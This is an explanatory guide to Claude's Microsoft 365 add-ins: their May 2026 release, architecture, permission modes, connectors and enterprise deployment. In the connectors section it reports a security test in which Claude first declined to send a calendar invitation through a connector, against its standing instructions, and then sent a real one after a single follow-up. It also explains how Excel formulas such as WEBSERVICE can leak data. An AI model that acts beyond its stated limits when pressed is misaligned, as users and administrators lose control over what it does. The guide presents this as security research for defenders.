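# Claude add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook: the May 2026 release and how to use it

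## What Anthropic released in May 2026

Claude is an AI assistant from the American company Anthropic. Since late 2025, Anthropic has also offered it inside Microsoft's Office programs through add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. An add-in is a small web application that runs in a side panel of an Office app and can read and change the open file. The user types a request in the panel, and Claude either answers there or edits the workbook, slides, document or draft email. Anthropic's *Claude for M365 overview* calls the add-ins Claude for M365. M365 is short for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's subscription package of Office apps, mail and storage.

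According to Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*, the add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint and Word became generally available on 7 May 2026, and the Outlook add-in entered public beta the same day. All four were available on Mac and Windows with every paid Claude plan. The paid plans at the time were Pro and Max for individuals, and Team and Enterprise for organisations.

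Anthropic says Claude can read and write cells, formulas, formatting, pivot tables and charts in Excel. In PowerPoint, it edits slides or makes new ones from the user's template. In Word, it drafts and revises text, and its edits can appear as tracked changes for the user to accept or reject. In Outlook, it sorts the inbox, summarises long threads, looks for meeting times and drafts replies, which the user sends.

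### Editing in the file, and what "beta" means

An add-in lets Claude edit the open file directly, so the user doesn't have to copy its answers over from a chat window. Suppose a sales forecast has a growth rate of 4% typed into thirty formulas, and its owner wants the rate in one cell so that changing it takes a single edit. In a chat window, Claude writes a corrected formula. The owner copies it into the sheet, fixes the cell references that don't match, fills it down thirty rows and checks whether it worked. In the Excel add-in, the owner types the same request beside the open workbook. Claude finds the cells that contain the 4%, puts the rate in a separate labelled cell, rewrites the thirty formulas to refer to it, and checks that the totals haven't changed.

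This is called agentic editing. The model plans several steps, carries them out in the file and looks at the results, instead of only suggesting text. Users no longer have to copy its suggestions into the file, but they also lose a check, because someone who pastes a formula by hand at least sees it, whereas a wrong edit by the add-in is already in the workbook when the owner starts looking.

General availability is the stage at which a maker offers a product as finished to all eligible customers, after any beta. A public beta is a test version open to all eligible customers. Both terms describe the maker's judgment of how ready the product is, not a measurement. Anthropic's announcement has five customer quotations about speed and quality but no test results. When the Excel add-in first appeared, The Decoder's *Anthropic expands Claude's financial tools for analysts* pointed out that neither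 Claude nor its rivals from Microsoft and OpenAI had a well-defined error rate for everyday office work, and general availability did not change that.

The Outlook add-in was in beta, and Anthropic's help article from that period, *Use Claude for Outlook*, advised against relying on it for unreviewed client correspondence, for deciding which emails matter, or, without suitable organisational controls, for mailboxes with privileged or regulated data. The article also advised against unattended sending, although the add-in had no permission to send mail.

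### Why some pages give 5 May

Secondary pages disagree on the release date. For example, claudekit's *Claude for Microsoft 365* gives 5 May 2026 as the date for both the general availability of the three add-ins and the start of the Outlook beta.

That date probably comes from Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, a post about ten ready-made agent templates for banks and investment firms. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic releases finance agents and Microsoft 365 add-ins* (2026) dates the post to 5 May. In the post's section on the add-ins, Anthropic called the ones for Excel, PowerPoint and Word "generally available" and wrote that Outlook was "coming soon", so claudekit's date is wrong for Outlook at least.

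Anthropic announced the release of all four add-ins on 7 May, in a post on X that the website traeai (2026) reproduced with its time stamp. The full announcement matches the post and begins with the words "Starting today". Anthropic had already described the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins as "generally available" on 5 May, so somebody may well have installed the finished version of those three on the 5th or 6th, but only 7 May fits Outlook.

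### From the first Excel beta to Outlook's general availability

The May release followed about six months of betas. The table's dates of 24 November, 5 February and 11 March come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The Word date comes from an update Anthropic added to *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* (2026), and the last row comes from Anthropic's online documentation as of 3 December 2026.

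| Date | What opened, and to whom | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Excel add-in, beta for selected business customers | The Decoder |
| 24 November 2025 | Excel beta widened to all Max, Team and Enterprise users | Anthropic |
| 24 January 2026 | Excel beta extended to the Pro plan | claudekit |
| 5 February 2026 | PowerPoint add-in, first version | Anthropic |
| 11 March 2026 | Shared conversation between Excel and PowerPoint, and Skills, on all paid plans | Anthropic |
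| 10 April 2026 | Word add-in, beta for Team and Enterprise | Anthropic |
| 7 May 2026 | Excel, PowerPoint and Word generally available, Outlook in public beta, on all paid plans | Anthropic |
| Between mid-July and 3 December 2026 | Outlook generally available on Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise | Anthropic |

The January date comes only from a claudekit page that misdates the Outlook beta, so it may also be wrong. The date matters little, though, because by 11 March Anthropic was describing the Excel and PowerPoint betas as open to everyone on a paid plan.

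In October 2025 the Excel add-in ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could analyse, edit and comment on a spreadsheet. In November Anthropic added support for pivot tables, charts and uploaded files. In February 2026, on the day it released the PowerPoint add-in, Anthropic moved the Excel add-in to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and added conditional formatting and pivot table editing.

The March update connected the add-ins, so one conversation could cover several open workbooks and presentations. Anthropic's example is an analyst who pulls company financials from an open workbook, builds a table of comparable firms in Excel and adds the valuation summary to a pitch deck, without explaining the data again at each step.

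The same update added Skills, which are saved sets of instructions that Claude applies to recurring tasks. If someone on a team saves a good procedure for variance analysis as a Skill, colleagues can start it with a click. Anthropic supplied a starter set, mostly for finance, which included Skills for checking a model for formula errors, cleaning messy data and reviewing a banking deck for inconsistent numbers. Skills that a user or organisation had already set up in the Claude app also worked in the add-ins.

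In March, organisations could also run the Excel and PowerPoint add-ins without Claude accounts for the first time, through a third-party platform. This is a cloud service (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry) or company gateway that connects the add-ins to a Claude model.

The Word add-in followed a month later in beta. The Decoder's *Claude now works across all three major Office apps* reported that it could rewrite highlighted text, respond to comments in a document and insert changes for the user to accept or reject one at a time.

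On 7 May, Pro subscribers, who could already use Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, gained Outlook and, unless Anthropic had widened the Word beta during April without announcing it, Word. The three older add-ins had a new label, and the shared conversation, which had included Word since the April beta, now included Outlook too. The announcement had more for IT departments. Microsoft's add-in store, AppSource, now had one listing for Excel, PowerPoint and Word together and a separate one for Outlook, and administrators could deploy both from the Microsoft admin center. Enterprise customers could stream a record of prompts, Claude's actions and the documents involved to their own logging system, and could see activity per user, per app and per day.

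Two statements in the announcement need correcting in light of later documentation. Anthropic wrote that organisations could reach all four add-ins through Amazon Bedrock, among other routes, but an older version of its *Use Claude for Outlook*, still online in mid-July, notes that the Outlook add-in did not support Bedrock. Support had been added by December. Anthropic also promised that conversations would persist with each file, so that a user could close the panel and continue the next day. In December, its Outlook documentation opened with a warning that some Windows users had lost their chat history and uploaded Skills in the Claude add-in after Microsoft's September and October updates, and that Anthropic and Microsoft were still working on a fix.

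The Outlook add-in left beta sometime between mid-July, when the documentation described it as "currently in beta", and 3 December, when the documentation described it as generally available. The release notes up to 12 November have no entry for the change, but they have none for 7 May either, so a missing entry is poor evidence that nothing happened. The beta label in older guides is out of date. The Free plan is still excluded, so a person with a free Claude account can install the Outlook add-in but cannot finish signing in.

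### Add-in, connector and Copilot

Anthropic and Microsoft offer three products that combine Claude with Microsoft 365, and their names are easy to confuse. "Claude for Microsoft 365" means the add-ins. The "Microsoft 365 connector" links Claude's own app to Microsoft 365. "Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot" means Microsoft's assistant running on Anthropic's models. The trade press has confused the products too. When the connector came out in October 2025, Thurrott's *Anthropic Claude Now Integrates with Microsoft 365* presented it as partly confirming the previous month's news that Microsoft 365 might get features powered by Claude, but that news was about Copilot.

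A connector lets Claude fetch data from an outside service or act in it. With the Microsoft 365 connector, the user stays in Claude's own chat and doesn't need to open Word or Excel. To answer a question about the state of a project, for example, Claude can search the organisation's SharePoint sites, OneDrive files, Outlook mail and Teams conversations. An add-in, by contrast, starts from the file or email on the screen. At first, the connector was available only to Team and Enterprise customers whose administrators had switched it on, but on 6 April McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Claude Microsoft 365 Integration for All User Plans* that Anthropic had opened it to every plan, including the free one. Someone with a free account can therefore have the connector without any of the add-ins.

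On 7 July 2026 Anthropic gave the connector write tools that let Claude create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, manage calendar events, and draft, organise and send email. Access to Teams stayed read-only. Before this change, Claude could only read through the connector and made edits through the add-ins. An organisation gets the write tools only after a Microsoft administrator consents to the wider permissions and an administrator enables the tools in Claude.

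Confusing the Outlook add-in with the connector could do real harm, because the connector can send email when its write tools are on. The add-in leaves every reply as an unsent draft, and the permissions Anthropic lists for it in December 2026 cover reading and changing mail and reading calendars, but not sending. A company that wants a person to click before any message is sent has to check the connector's settings.

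Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant in Microsoft 365, can use models from several companies. It added Claude models in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they were available in Researcher, Copilot's tool for long research questions, and in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Customers had to opt in, and an administrator had to enable Anthropic's models first. By March 2026 a Claude model also powered Agent Mode in Excel, Copilot's version of agentic editing, and Anthropic's May announcement mentioned PowerPoint as well.

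An Excel user can therefore have two assistants in the same workbook, one from Microsoft and one from Anthropic, both running on Claude models. They are still separate products with separate licences and admin settings, and saving a Skill in a Claude account does not make it available in Copilot. The overlap will soon be more common. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) tells administrators to expect Claude to be on by default in Copilot from 9 December, so an organisation could then be using Claude in its spreadsheets without having any Claude accounts.

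On 2 December, Anthropic announced in *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* that Enterprise customers can stop Claude from reading files and email with certain confidentiality labels. It describes the blocking as "best-effort". The setting covers the connector, as well as the four add-ins when people sign in with an account from the organisation. The announcement does not list Copilot, so a company that uses Claude there has to set limits with Microsoft's own controls.

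## How the add-ins read and change an open file

The Claude panel is a web page. When someone opens it, the Office app loads the page from an Anthropic address, pivot.claude.ai, into a small browser inside the app. The page also loads Office.js, Microsoft's programming interface that lets an add-in read and change an open file or email, which an ordinary web page can't do. The Claude model runs on a server. It works only from what the add-in sends it, and it can change the file only by having the add-in make the change.

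### One request, step by step

Take again the sales forecast whose owner wants the 4% growth rate moved out of thirty formulas and into one cell.

1. The add-in puts together a request. Pluto Security, a security company that inspected the add-ins' network traffic after the May release, found that each request contains Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude, the conversation so far, the user's new message, a list of tools and a description of the open file.
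2. The add-in sends the request to a Claude model, which replies with text for the user or with a call to one of the tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by name. In Excel, for example, get_range_as_csv fetches the contents of a range of cells.
3. The add-in runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The add-in sends the longer conversation back to the model, which calls another tool or answers.
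5. When the model answers without calling a tool, the turn is over.

For the forecast, Claude would probably need at least four tool calls: one to read the headings, one to read the formulas, one to write the changes and one to reread the totals. Some organisations can follow the loop in their own logs, which use a standard format called OpenTelemetry. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* lists one record for the user's message, one for each model call and one for each tool call. The tool call records include the number of cells the tool read or wrote.

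One tool, execute_office_js, runs a script that Claude has just written. The script can go through all thirty formulas at once, where a fixed command might change one range at a time. Scripts can also fail. Anthropic mentions some that time out, some that Office rejects partway and some that the add-in blocks. Anthropic also counts how often a tool writes to a workbook while the user is editing a cell, so it's better to leave the workbook alone until Claude has finished.

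### Where the requests go

For people who sign in with a Claude account, model requests go to api.anthropic.com/v1/messages, and connector calls, such as those to Slack, go through mcp-proxy.anthropic.com. Anthropic runs both addresses. The proxy passes the call to the outside service, and the result comes back into the conversation like any other tool result. The table lists the main addresses from Anthropic's *Use Claude for M365 with third-party platforms*, which also covers ordinary Claude accounts.

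| Address | What the add-in uses it for |
|---|---|
| pivot.claude.ai | The panel itself, usage data and dictated audio |
| appsforoffice.microsoft.com | The Office.js script |
| api.anthropic.com | Model requests, uploaded files and code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers |
| mcp-proxy.anthropic.com | Connector calls |
| bridge.claudeusercontent.com | Cross-app mode, in which one conversation covers files open in several Office apps |
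| graph.microsoft.com | Mailbox and calendar data, in Outlook only |

When an organisation uses a third-party platform, the panel still loads from pivot.claude.ai, but prompts and replies travel between the add-in and the organisation's chosen cloud service or gateway. The panel calls only the connectors an administrator has set up, and it calls them directly from the user's computer, without Anthropic's proxy.

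### What the model receives

The Word add-in sends far more than the other add-ins do. Pluto Security found that it sends the document's whole text with every prompt, even an unrelated one. In one test, Pluto put five marker phrases in a document, one of them a random string in the last paragraph, and asked Claude "What's 47 times 23?" The request contained all five markers.

The Excel and PowerPoint add-ins first sent an outline of the file, with sheet names and row and column counts for Excel, or slide identifiers and layout names for PowerPoint. Claude then used tool calls to fetch cells or slide text when the task needed them, so asking the same arithmetic question with a confidential workbook open sent no cell contents. Anthropic told Pluto that the add-ins were working as designed, so the difference probably remains after later updates.

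How much of the file Claude reads affects the quality of its answers as well as privacy. In Word, Claude has the full text from the start. In a workbook with forty sheets, it has only the sheet names and the ranges it selected, so it can miss an assumption on a sheet it never opened. Naming the sheet or range in the request is an easy way to avoid this.

In Excel, Claude reads formulas as well as values, so it can tell a typed 4% from a calculated one. In Word, according to Anthropic, it reads comments, tracked changes, footnotes, tables and bookmarks along with the text. In PowerPoint, it also reads the slide master (the template behind the slides), layouts, fonts and colour scheme.

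### Whether Claude can see a slide

In May 2026 the AI vendor MindStudio wrote that the PowerPoint add-in converted slides to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists, and gave Claude that text without a picture of the slide. In one tutorial, Claude reported overlapping text on a slide where nothing overlapped. In another post, MindStudio quoted Anthropic as acknowledging that the conversion could lose information in graphics and images. Pluto's capture of the traffic fits this account, because it showed a tool named read_slide_text fetching slide content.

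In December it is less clear whether the PowerPoint add-in still has this problem. Anthropic no longer lists it among the add-in's current limitations, but does not mention giving Claude an image of the finished slide either. It may have fixed the problem without announcing it. Until Anthropic documents a fix, it is safer to assume that Claude infers how a slide looks from its text and structure, and that its remarks about overlaps, cut-off text or the contents of a picture are guesses. It also makes sense to be cautious about what Claude says about page breaks in Word.

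A user who wants Claude's opinion on how a deck looks can export it as a PDF and attach that to the conversation. This should work better than asking about the open file, because Claude can probably see the pages of an attachment. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* suggests attaching scanned statements for Claude to turn into data, which it could hardly do from text alone.

### Approving edits

The add-ins have three permission modes: "Ask before edits", "Accept all edits" and "Skip all permissions". In "Ask before edits" mode, each built-in editing tool runs only after the user approves the change on a card in the panel. In the other two modes, most of these tools run without waiting for approval. Most read-only tools need no approval in any mode.

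Anthropic says the add-in starts a script immediately and pauses it only if it reaches a step that needs approval, such as a change to the document in "Ask before edits". A script that only reads can finish without the user seeing an approval card. In the log, a script's approval field usually has the value "deferred", which the August documentation defined as "queued for review". The current documentation omits that definition, and a script marked "deferred" may have run without anyone reviewing it. To find every script, administrators have to search for the tool's name, execute_office_js.

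Anthropic does not fully document what "Skip all permissions" skips beyond "Accept all edits". The button that turns it on is labelled "Dangerously always allow". Even in this mode, a script stops for approval before a step that the add-in treats as a security risk, and before a mailbox search that the user hasn't allowed. Organisations on third-party platforms can restrict which modes their users can choose. One setting keeps everyone in "Ask before edits", and another removes the "Dangerously always allow" button and moves people who had already pressed it to "Accept all edits".

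The security check is easiest to see in Excel, where a formula can reach outside the workbook. WEBSERVICE fetches a web address, and a formula can build that address from the contents of other cells, which sends those contents to whoever runs the site. In June, Anthropic's list of functions that bring up a confirmation included WEBSERVICE, STOCKHISTORY and IMAGE, as well as INDIRECT, which builds a cell reference from text, and functions that run commands or code. INDIRECT is common in ordinary financial models, so a confirmation isn't always a sign that something is wrong, but it is a reason to read the formula.

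In Excel, Claude separately warns the user before it overwrites existing data, according to Anthropic. Anthropic describes this warning only for Excel and doesn't explain what triggers it or whether it still appears when the user has accepted all edits in advance. A person who relies on the warning should stay in "Ask before edits" and keep a copy of the file. Office's undo command also works on Claude's changes in Excel and Word.

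A user who approves a card for a script that rewrites thirty formulas has not checked each formula. "Ask before edits" is still the better setting for a workbook that other people depend on. In a throwaway copy, it is often quicker to accept every edit and then check the result, which the user would need to do under either setting.

### Skills and per-app instructions

Skills and per-app instructions let users guide Claude without retyping the same directions in every request. Claude uses a relevant Skill automatically, or the user can type / in the panel and choose one. Anthropic's example is /deck-check in PowerPoint. The list shows only Skills that suit the app.

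Claude's choice of Skill depends heavily on each Skill's description. Anthropic says the add-in sends the model the name and description of every Skill that an administrator supplies through a third-party platform, and does so with each request. A vague description therefore makes a Skill easy to miss, and a long one adds to the size and cost of every request. The add-in can take up to 200 of these Skills from an organisation, ten times the limit in an earlier version of the documentation.

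To set per-app instructions, the user opens Settings in the panel and writes preferences in the Instructions field, such as thousand separators in Excel or one-line bullets in PowerPoint. The instructions apply to every conversation in that app but not to other apps, so someone who wants amounts in euros everywhere has to write that in each one. Claude can propose a change to the saved instructions, but the add-in asks the user before saving it.

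The Instructions field suits conventions that always apply, such as "Show negative numbers in red." A Skill is better for procedures with several steps, such as a month-end variance analysis with its sources, thresholds and layout.

### Connectors inside a document

To use a connector from the panel, the user clicks the + button under the message box and selects Connectors. Anthropic mentions S&P Global, LSEG and Daloopa as common choices for financial data, and an organisation can add its own. An analyst could have Claude fetch a company's reported revenue through a connector and write it into the open model.

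In the add-ins, Claude can also use connectors that the user set up for other purposes. Pluto Security found that Anthropic told Claude, in its standing instructions for Excel and PowerPoint, that it could not send emails or messages or connect to outside services. But the request containing those instructions also included tools from the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack connectors. In a PowerPoint test, Claude first declined to send a calendar invitation and offered to make a slide of one, but went ahead with the real invitation after one follow-up. Anthropic said the instructions were product guidance, not a security control.

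So a refusal in the panel is weak evidence that Claude can't do something. The approval card is a firmer limit, because the add-in doesn't run the action until the user answers. Anthropic says Claude asks before each connector action unless the user has pressed "Always allow" for that connector, and a few actions, such as sending mail through the Microsoft 365 connector, need approval every time. The edit modes don't affect these approvals, so a connector set to "Always allow" can act without asking even when "Ask before edits" is on. To prevent Claude from ever posting to Slack from a workbook, a user can disconnect Slack in Claude's settings.

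### The model menu and long conversations

The panel's menu of models can be shorter than the one in Claude's own app. Anthropic offers only the models it considers best for Office work, and an organisation's settings can shorten the list further for some roles. On a third-party platform, the choice depends on what the platform offers and what the administrator has configured.

Long conversations can also fill the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Every tool result uses up some of that space. When a conversation nears the limit, the add-in automatically has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction.

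A summary leaves things out. Claude can reread the cells and slides with its tools, but a preference the user mentioned two hours earlier exists only in the conversation and may be lost. Important constraints are worth repeating late in a long session or putting in the Instructions field, where compaction doesn't affect them. For an unrelated task, a new chat is better.

### How a conversation reopens with its file

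When a user opens the Claude panel in a file where they have used it before, the add-in restores their latest conversation from that file and shows a notice saying so. According to Anthropic, the add-in keeps chat history in browser storage on the user's device, not in the file, and writes a random identifier named claude.fileId into the workbook, presentation or document. When the panel opens, the add-in uses this identifier to find the matching conversation.

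The identifier stays in the file when the user renames, moves or copies it, including with "Save As", so the panel still offers the old conversation and the user can select Continue. The file contains only the identifier, not the conversation. A colleague who receives the file can therefore tell that someone used the add-in with it but can't see the conversation, and a user who moves from an office computer to a laptop starts with an empty panel.

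Excel users can keep a record of their exchanges with Claude in the file by turning on session logging, which is off by default. Claude then keeps a sheet named Claude Log as the first tab and adds a row for each exchange, with the date, the request, what Claude did and the result. The sheet stays in the workbook after the user turns logging off, so it needs deleting before the file goes to anyone who shouldn't see the log.

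Locally stored chat history is easily lost, and how it is kept depends on the platform. On a Mac, each Office app keeps its own history. On Windows, history is tied to the signed-in Office account, so a user whose chats have vanished should first check whether they are in the right account. In Office on the web, the browser may clear the history at any time.

The Windows problem that followed Microsoft's September and October updates comes from the same design. Office can open the add-in with a new, empty storage folder, leaving old chats and uploaded Skills on the device in a folder the add-in no longer reads. Anthropic warns against clearing the Office add-in cache, a common first fix for add-in trouble, because that permanently deletes the old data. An IT administrator can copy the old folder back into place. To avoid losing data, users can save uploaded Skills to their Claude account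 and download transcripts of conversations they need to keep.

The user can also delete the history in Settings. This removes only the copy on the device. Anthropic normally deletes the copy on its servers within 30 days.

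## Installing the add-ins for one person or an organisation

A person with a paid Claude plan and a current Microsoft 365 subscription can install the add-ins from Microsoft's store without help. In an organisation, an administrator has to choose who gets the add-ins, approve the Outlook add-in's access to mailboxes, and decide whether people use the model through Claude accounts or a third-party platform.

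### Installing for one person

The first step is to check that the Claude plan is Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise. When someone on the Free plan tries to sign in to the Outlook add-in, the browser page lists the plans that include it, and the panel keeps showing a sign-in code. Anyone who also belongs to an organisation with a Team or Enterprise plan can select "Try a different account" on that page instead of upgrading.

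On Windows, Anthropic lists only the Microsoft 365 subscription versions of Excel, Word and Outlook as supported. The 2016 and 2019 editions sold as a one-time purchase don't work.

| App | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | Web; Windows with a subscription, build 16.0.13127.20296 or later; Mac version 16.46 or later | 2016 and 2019 perpetual or volume-licence editions; iPad; Android |
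| Word | Web; Windows with a subscription, Version 2205 or later; Mac version 16.61 or later | 2016 and 2019 perpetual or volume-licence editions; iPad; Android; old .doc files |
| Outlook | Web; new and classic Outlook on Windows with a subscription; Mac with a subscription | 2016 and 2019 perpetual or volume-licence editions; iPhone and iPad; Android |

The Word add-in needs a newer version of Office than the Excel add-in does, so on a computer that hasn't been updated for years, Claude may run in Excel but not in Word. A .doc file works once the user saves it as .docx. Anthropic hasn't tested the Outlook add-in with the perpetual editions of Office 2021 and 2024, and Microsoft ended support for Office 2021 on 13 October 2026. People with those editions are better off trying Office on the web.

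The Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins work with a personal, work or school Microsoft account, although an employer can restrict what people install. The Outlook add-in needs a mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. It doesn't work with Gmail, Yahoo, iCloud, IMAP or POP accounts added to Outlook, mail on a company's own Exchange server, shared mailboxes, or mailboxes opened as a delegate.

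The installation itself has four steps:

1. Open the listing in Microsoft's add-in store, signed in with the Microsoft account used in Office. "Claude for Microsoft 365" covers Excel, PowerPoint and Word, and "Claude for Outlook" is separate. The store appears under three names in Anthropic's instructions: AppSource, Office Store and Microsoft Marketplace.
2. Select "Get it now".
3. Open the Office app and start Claude from Home, Add-ins on Windows or Tools, Add-ins on a Mac. In Outlook, select an email first.
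4. Select "Log in" in the panel. The add-in shows a one-time code and opens claude.ai in the browser. Once the user approves the sign-in there, the panel connects, with nothing to paste back.

In Outlook, the Claude button can be hard to find. On the web and in new Outlook for Windows, it is under Apps on the message's action bar. In classic Outlook, it is on the Home tab or under All Apps, and on a Mac it is on the toolbar or behind the ellipsis button. Classic Outlook and Outlook for Mac also turn add-ins off unless the Reading Pane is to the right of the message list or below it, so it's worth checking that setting before reinstalling anything.

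### Deploying to an organisation

An administrator deploys the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins together from the Microsoft 365 admin center:

1. Open Org Settings under Settings, choose "User owned apps and services" and switch on the option that gives users access to the Office Store.
2. Go to Settings, Integrated apps, Add-ins, and search for "Claude for Microsoft 365".
3. Assign the add-in to a small pilot group and deploy it.
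4. Once the pilot group can sign in and work, add more people to the assignment. This doesn't require a new deployment.

Deploying the add-in installs it in people's Office apps but doesn't give them a Claude plan. Unless the organisation uses a third-party platform, each person still signs in with a Claude account, so it makes sense to assign the add-in to the people who have one.

If an organisation keeps the Office Store closed, add-ins that its administrator deploys from the store may not appear for users, so Anthropic recommends deploying from a manifest instead. A manifest is an XML file that contains the add-in's name and the address from which Office should load it. Excel and Word have separate manifests. The administrator downloads the file, goes to Settings > Integrated apps, selects "Upload custom apps" and "Office Add-in", and uploads it. The administrator can then assign the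 add-in to the whole organisation, to specific users or groups, or only to themselves for a first test. This takes more work than opening the store, but it doesn't let employees install other companies' add-ins.

The network must also allow the addresses the add-in uses for its panel and the model, as well as two for sign-in: claude.ai and hcaptcha.com, which runs a browser check on the sign-in page. Organisations that allow Claude sign-ins only from their own internet addresses should send traffic for bridge.claudeusercontent.com through the same proxy as their other Claude traffic. Otherwise, cross-app mode stops working, though everything else still works.

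### Outlook's listing and mailbox consent

Outlook needs its own deployment because Microsoft uses a different manifest format for mail add-ins. The administrator finds "Claude for Outlook" in Integrated apps and assigns it the same way. The Office Store setting doesn't apply to Outlook add-ins, so it can stay off.

The organisation also has to complete a second step, which is easy to miss: consenting once to Claude's use of Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which it reaches the wider mailbox and the calendar. According to Anthropic, a Global Administrator or a Cloud Application Administrator can do this by opening a consent link and selecting Accept. The screen lists four permissions: Mail.ReadWrite, Calendars.Read, User.Read and offline_access. None of them covers sending mail. Consent takes effect immediately, though the add-in itself may take days to appear.

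Before accepting the permission request, the administrator should check that it comes from Anthropic's application. Anthropic gives the application's name as "Claude for Office", its verified publisher as "Anthropic, PBC" and its ID as c2995f31-11e7-4882-b7a7-ef9def0a0266. Organisations that don't allow consent to an outside company's application can register their own in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's system for managing work accounts, and put that application's ID in the manifest. Organisations in Microsoft's GCC High and DoD government clouds, or in the cloud that 21Vianet operates in China, have to do this because Anthropic's application exists only in the global cloud.

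If nobody has given consent, users may see "Your admin needs to approve access" when they open the panel. They can copy a link for the administrator and select "Continue without mailbox access" in the meantime. Claude then works on the open email but can't sort the inbox, search it or look up free times. The similar message "Your admin needs to grant you access" appears when the organisation requires an administrator to assign each person individually and this user hasn't been assigned.

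### Claude accounts or a third-party platform

An organisation can let people sign in with Claude accounts or connect the add-ins to a third-party platform (Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry or a gateway). The panel looks much the same either way, but some features are missing on third-party platforms. The table is based on Anthropic's comparison.

| | Claude accounts | Third-party platform |
|---|---|---|
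| Who holds the contract | The user or organisation, with Anthropic | The organisation, with its cloud provider or the provider behind its gateway |
| Where prompts go | Anthropic | The chosen provider, directly or through the gateway |
| Cross-app mode | Yes | No |
| Dictation | Yes | No |
| Connectors | Anthropic's directory and the organisation's own | Only those an administrator sets up |
| Web search | Yes | Vertex AI, Foundry and some gateways, but not Bedrock |
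| Code that Claude runs on a server | Yes | Foundry and some gateways, but not Bedrock or Vertex AI |
| File uploads | Yes | Yes, but code on the server can't use the files |
| Models in Outlook | Those in the user's model menu | Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5 and later |

Companies may choose a third-party platform to keep prompts away from Anthropic, but some platforms do this better than others. With Bedrock and Vertex AI, Anthropic says it has no access to prompts or replies, only to metadata such as token counts. With Foundry, Anthropic operates the models as a processor for Microsoft. If a Foundry deployment is hosted on Azure, prompts stay within Azure except for content that Anthropic's safety systems flag. If it is hosted on Anthropic, Anthropic's infrastructure processes everything. A gateway can also pass requests straight to Anthropic's API, so using one doesn't necessarily keep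 prompts away from Anthropic.

The restriction on Outlook models can cause problems for a company that already uses the other add-ins. Bedrock and Vertex AI connections need Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a later model. If only Sonnet 4.5 is available, Excel can work while messages fail in Outlook or the model menu is missing there. The rule was stricter in June 2026, when Anthropic listed Opus 4.7 as the only model for Outlook on these platforms.

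The setup work also varies. Anthropic's setup wizard, which runs inside Claude as a plug-in, collects the connection details and writes the manifests, with a second file for Outlook. For Bedrock, it creates the Amazon role that lets people with Microsoft work accounts call the model. For Vertex AI, an administrator has to create a sign-in client by hand in Google's console, and users sign in with Google accounts. Foundry can use a shared key or each person's Microsoft work account. A gateway usually needs an address and an access token. Individual sign-in is safer than a shared key because the add-in stores the key unencrypted on every user's device.

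Bedrock suits a company that already buys its AI through Amazon and mainly wants Claude to edit one file at a time. If people often move figures from Excel into PowerPoint, Claude accounts are the better choice, because no third-party platform supports cross-app mode. Anthropic is also previewing a mixed arrangement in which people sign in with Claude accounts but prompts go to the organisation's own provider. Organisations can't yet use this for everyday work, and it has the same feature limits as a third-party platform.

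### When installation or sign-in fails

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment from Integrated apps fails | The administrator has a temporary role, which the page doesn't recognise | Deploy from an account with a permanently active role |
| The add-in doesn't appear for people who should have it | Rollout can take 72 hours, or the Office Store is closed | Wait, restart the Office app, then deploy from the manifest |
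| "Get it now" for Outlook leads back to the same page | Wrong Microsoft account, or no "My Marketplace Apps" role in Exchange Online | Switch accounts, or ask the administrator for the role |
| Sign-in fails because the browser "couldn't be verified" | The network blocks hcaptcha.com | Allow it and its subdomains |
| The panel can't load Office's add-in library | The network blocks appsforoffice.microsoft.com | Allow that address |
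| In Outlook, Claude can't read attachments or change an open draft | Chrome, Edge or the WebView2 Runtime is at version 137 or earlier, or a content blocker interferes | Update the software or turn off the blocker |
| Users still get old settings after a manifest change | The manifest has the same version number as before | Raise the number and upload the file again |
| A gateway returns a 404 error | The address in the settings is wrong, perhaps because it includes /v1/messages | Enter only the base address |

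The fault with temporary roles comes from Microsoft, which tracks it as number 11126536. Many companies use Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management to give administrators their powers only for as long as they need them. The Integrated apps page doesn't recognise roles activated this way, so companies that take this precaution get the error. Giving one account a permanent role avoids the error, and the company should be able to remove that role after the deployment. Individuals can still install the add-in themselves if the company allows it.

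Anthropic gives inconsistent figures for the deployment delay, with up to 72 hours for ordinary deployments and up to 24 hours for those on third-party platforms. It is safer to allow three days before telling staff about the add-in, because someone who changes settings on the first afternoon may be trying to fix a deployment that is only slow.

Some manifests for third-party deployments from before the autumn put a gateway token or other secret after a question mark in the add-in's address, where it ends up in server logs. Since 19 October 2026 the add-in has ignored several kinds of secret in that position, so it may open without the credentials it needs. Moving the secret after a # sign fixes the connection, but it is better to have people sign in with their work accounts and keep secrets out of the manifest.

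### Chat history and Skills missing on Windows

The Windows fault that hides chat history and uploaded Skills appeared with Microsoft 365 Versions 2608 and 2609, the September and October 2026 updates. An affected user who opens Claude sees the welcome screens again. Anthropic's support staff can't restore the old data to the add-in, so the organisation's IT department or whoever looks after the computer has to do it.

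Anthropic gives a procedure that copies the old data back without deleting anything:

1. Close every Office app, including Outlook, and back up the add-in's data with Anthropic's export script.
2. List the add-in's storage folders. The right one is the folder that Office last wrote to just before the history stopped appearing.
3. Open one affected app, send Claude a test message and check which folder Office is using now.
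4. Close Office again, rename the current data folders inside it, and copy the old ones in under the original names.

An administrator does this in PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool, on the affected computer while signed in as the user. The backup contains conversations and sign-in credentials, so it needs the same protection as a password.

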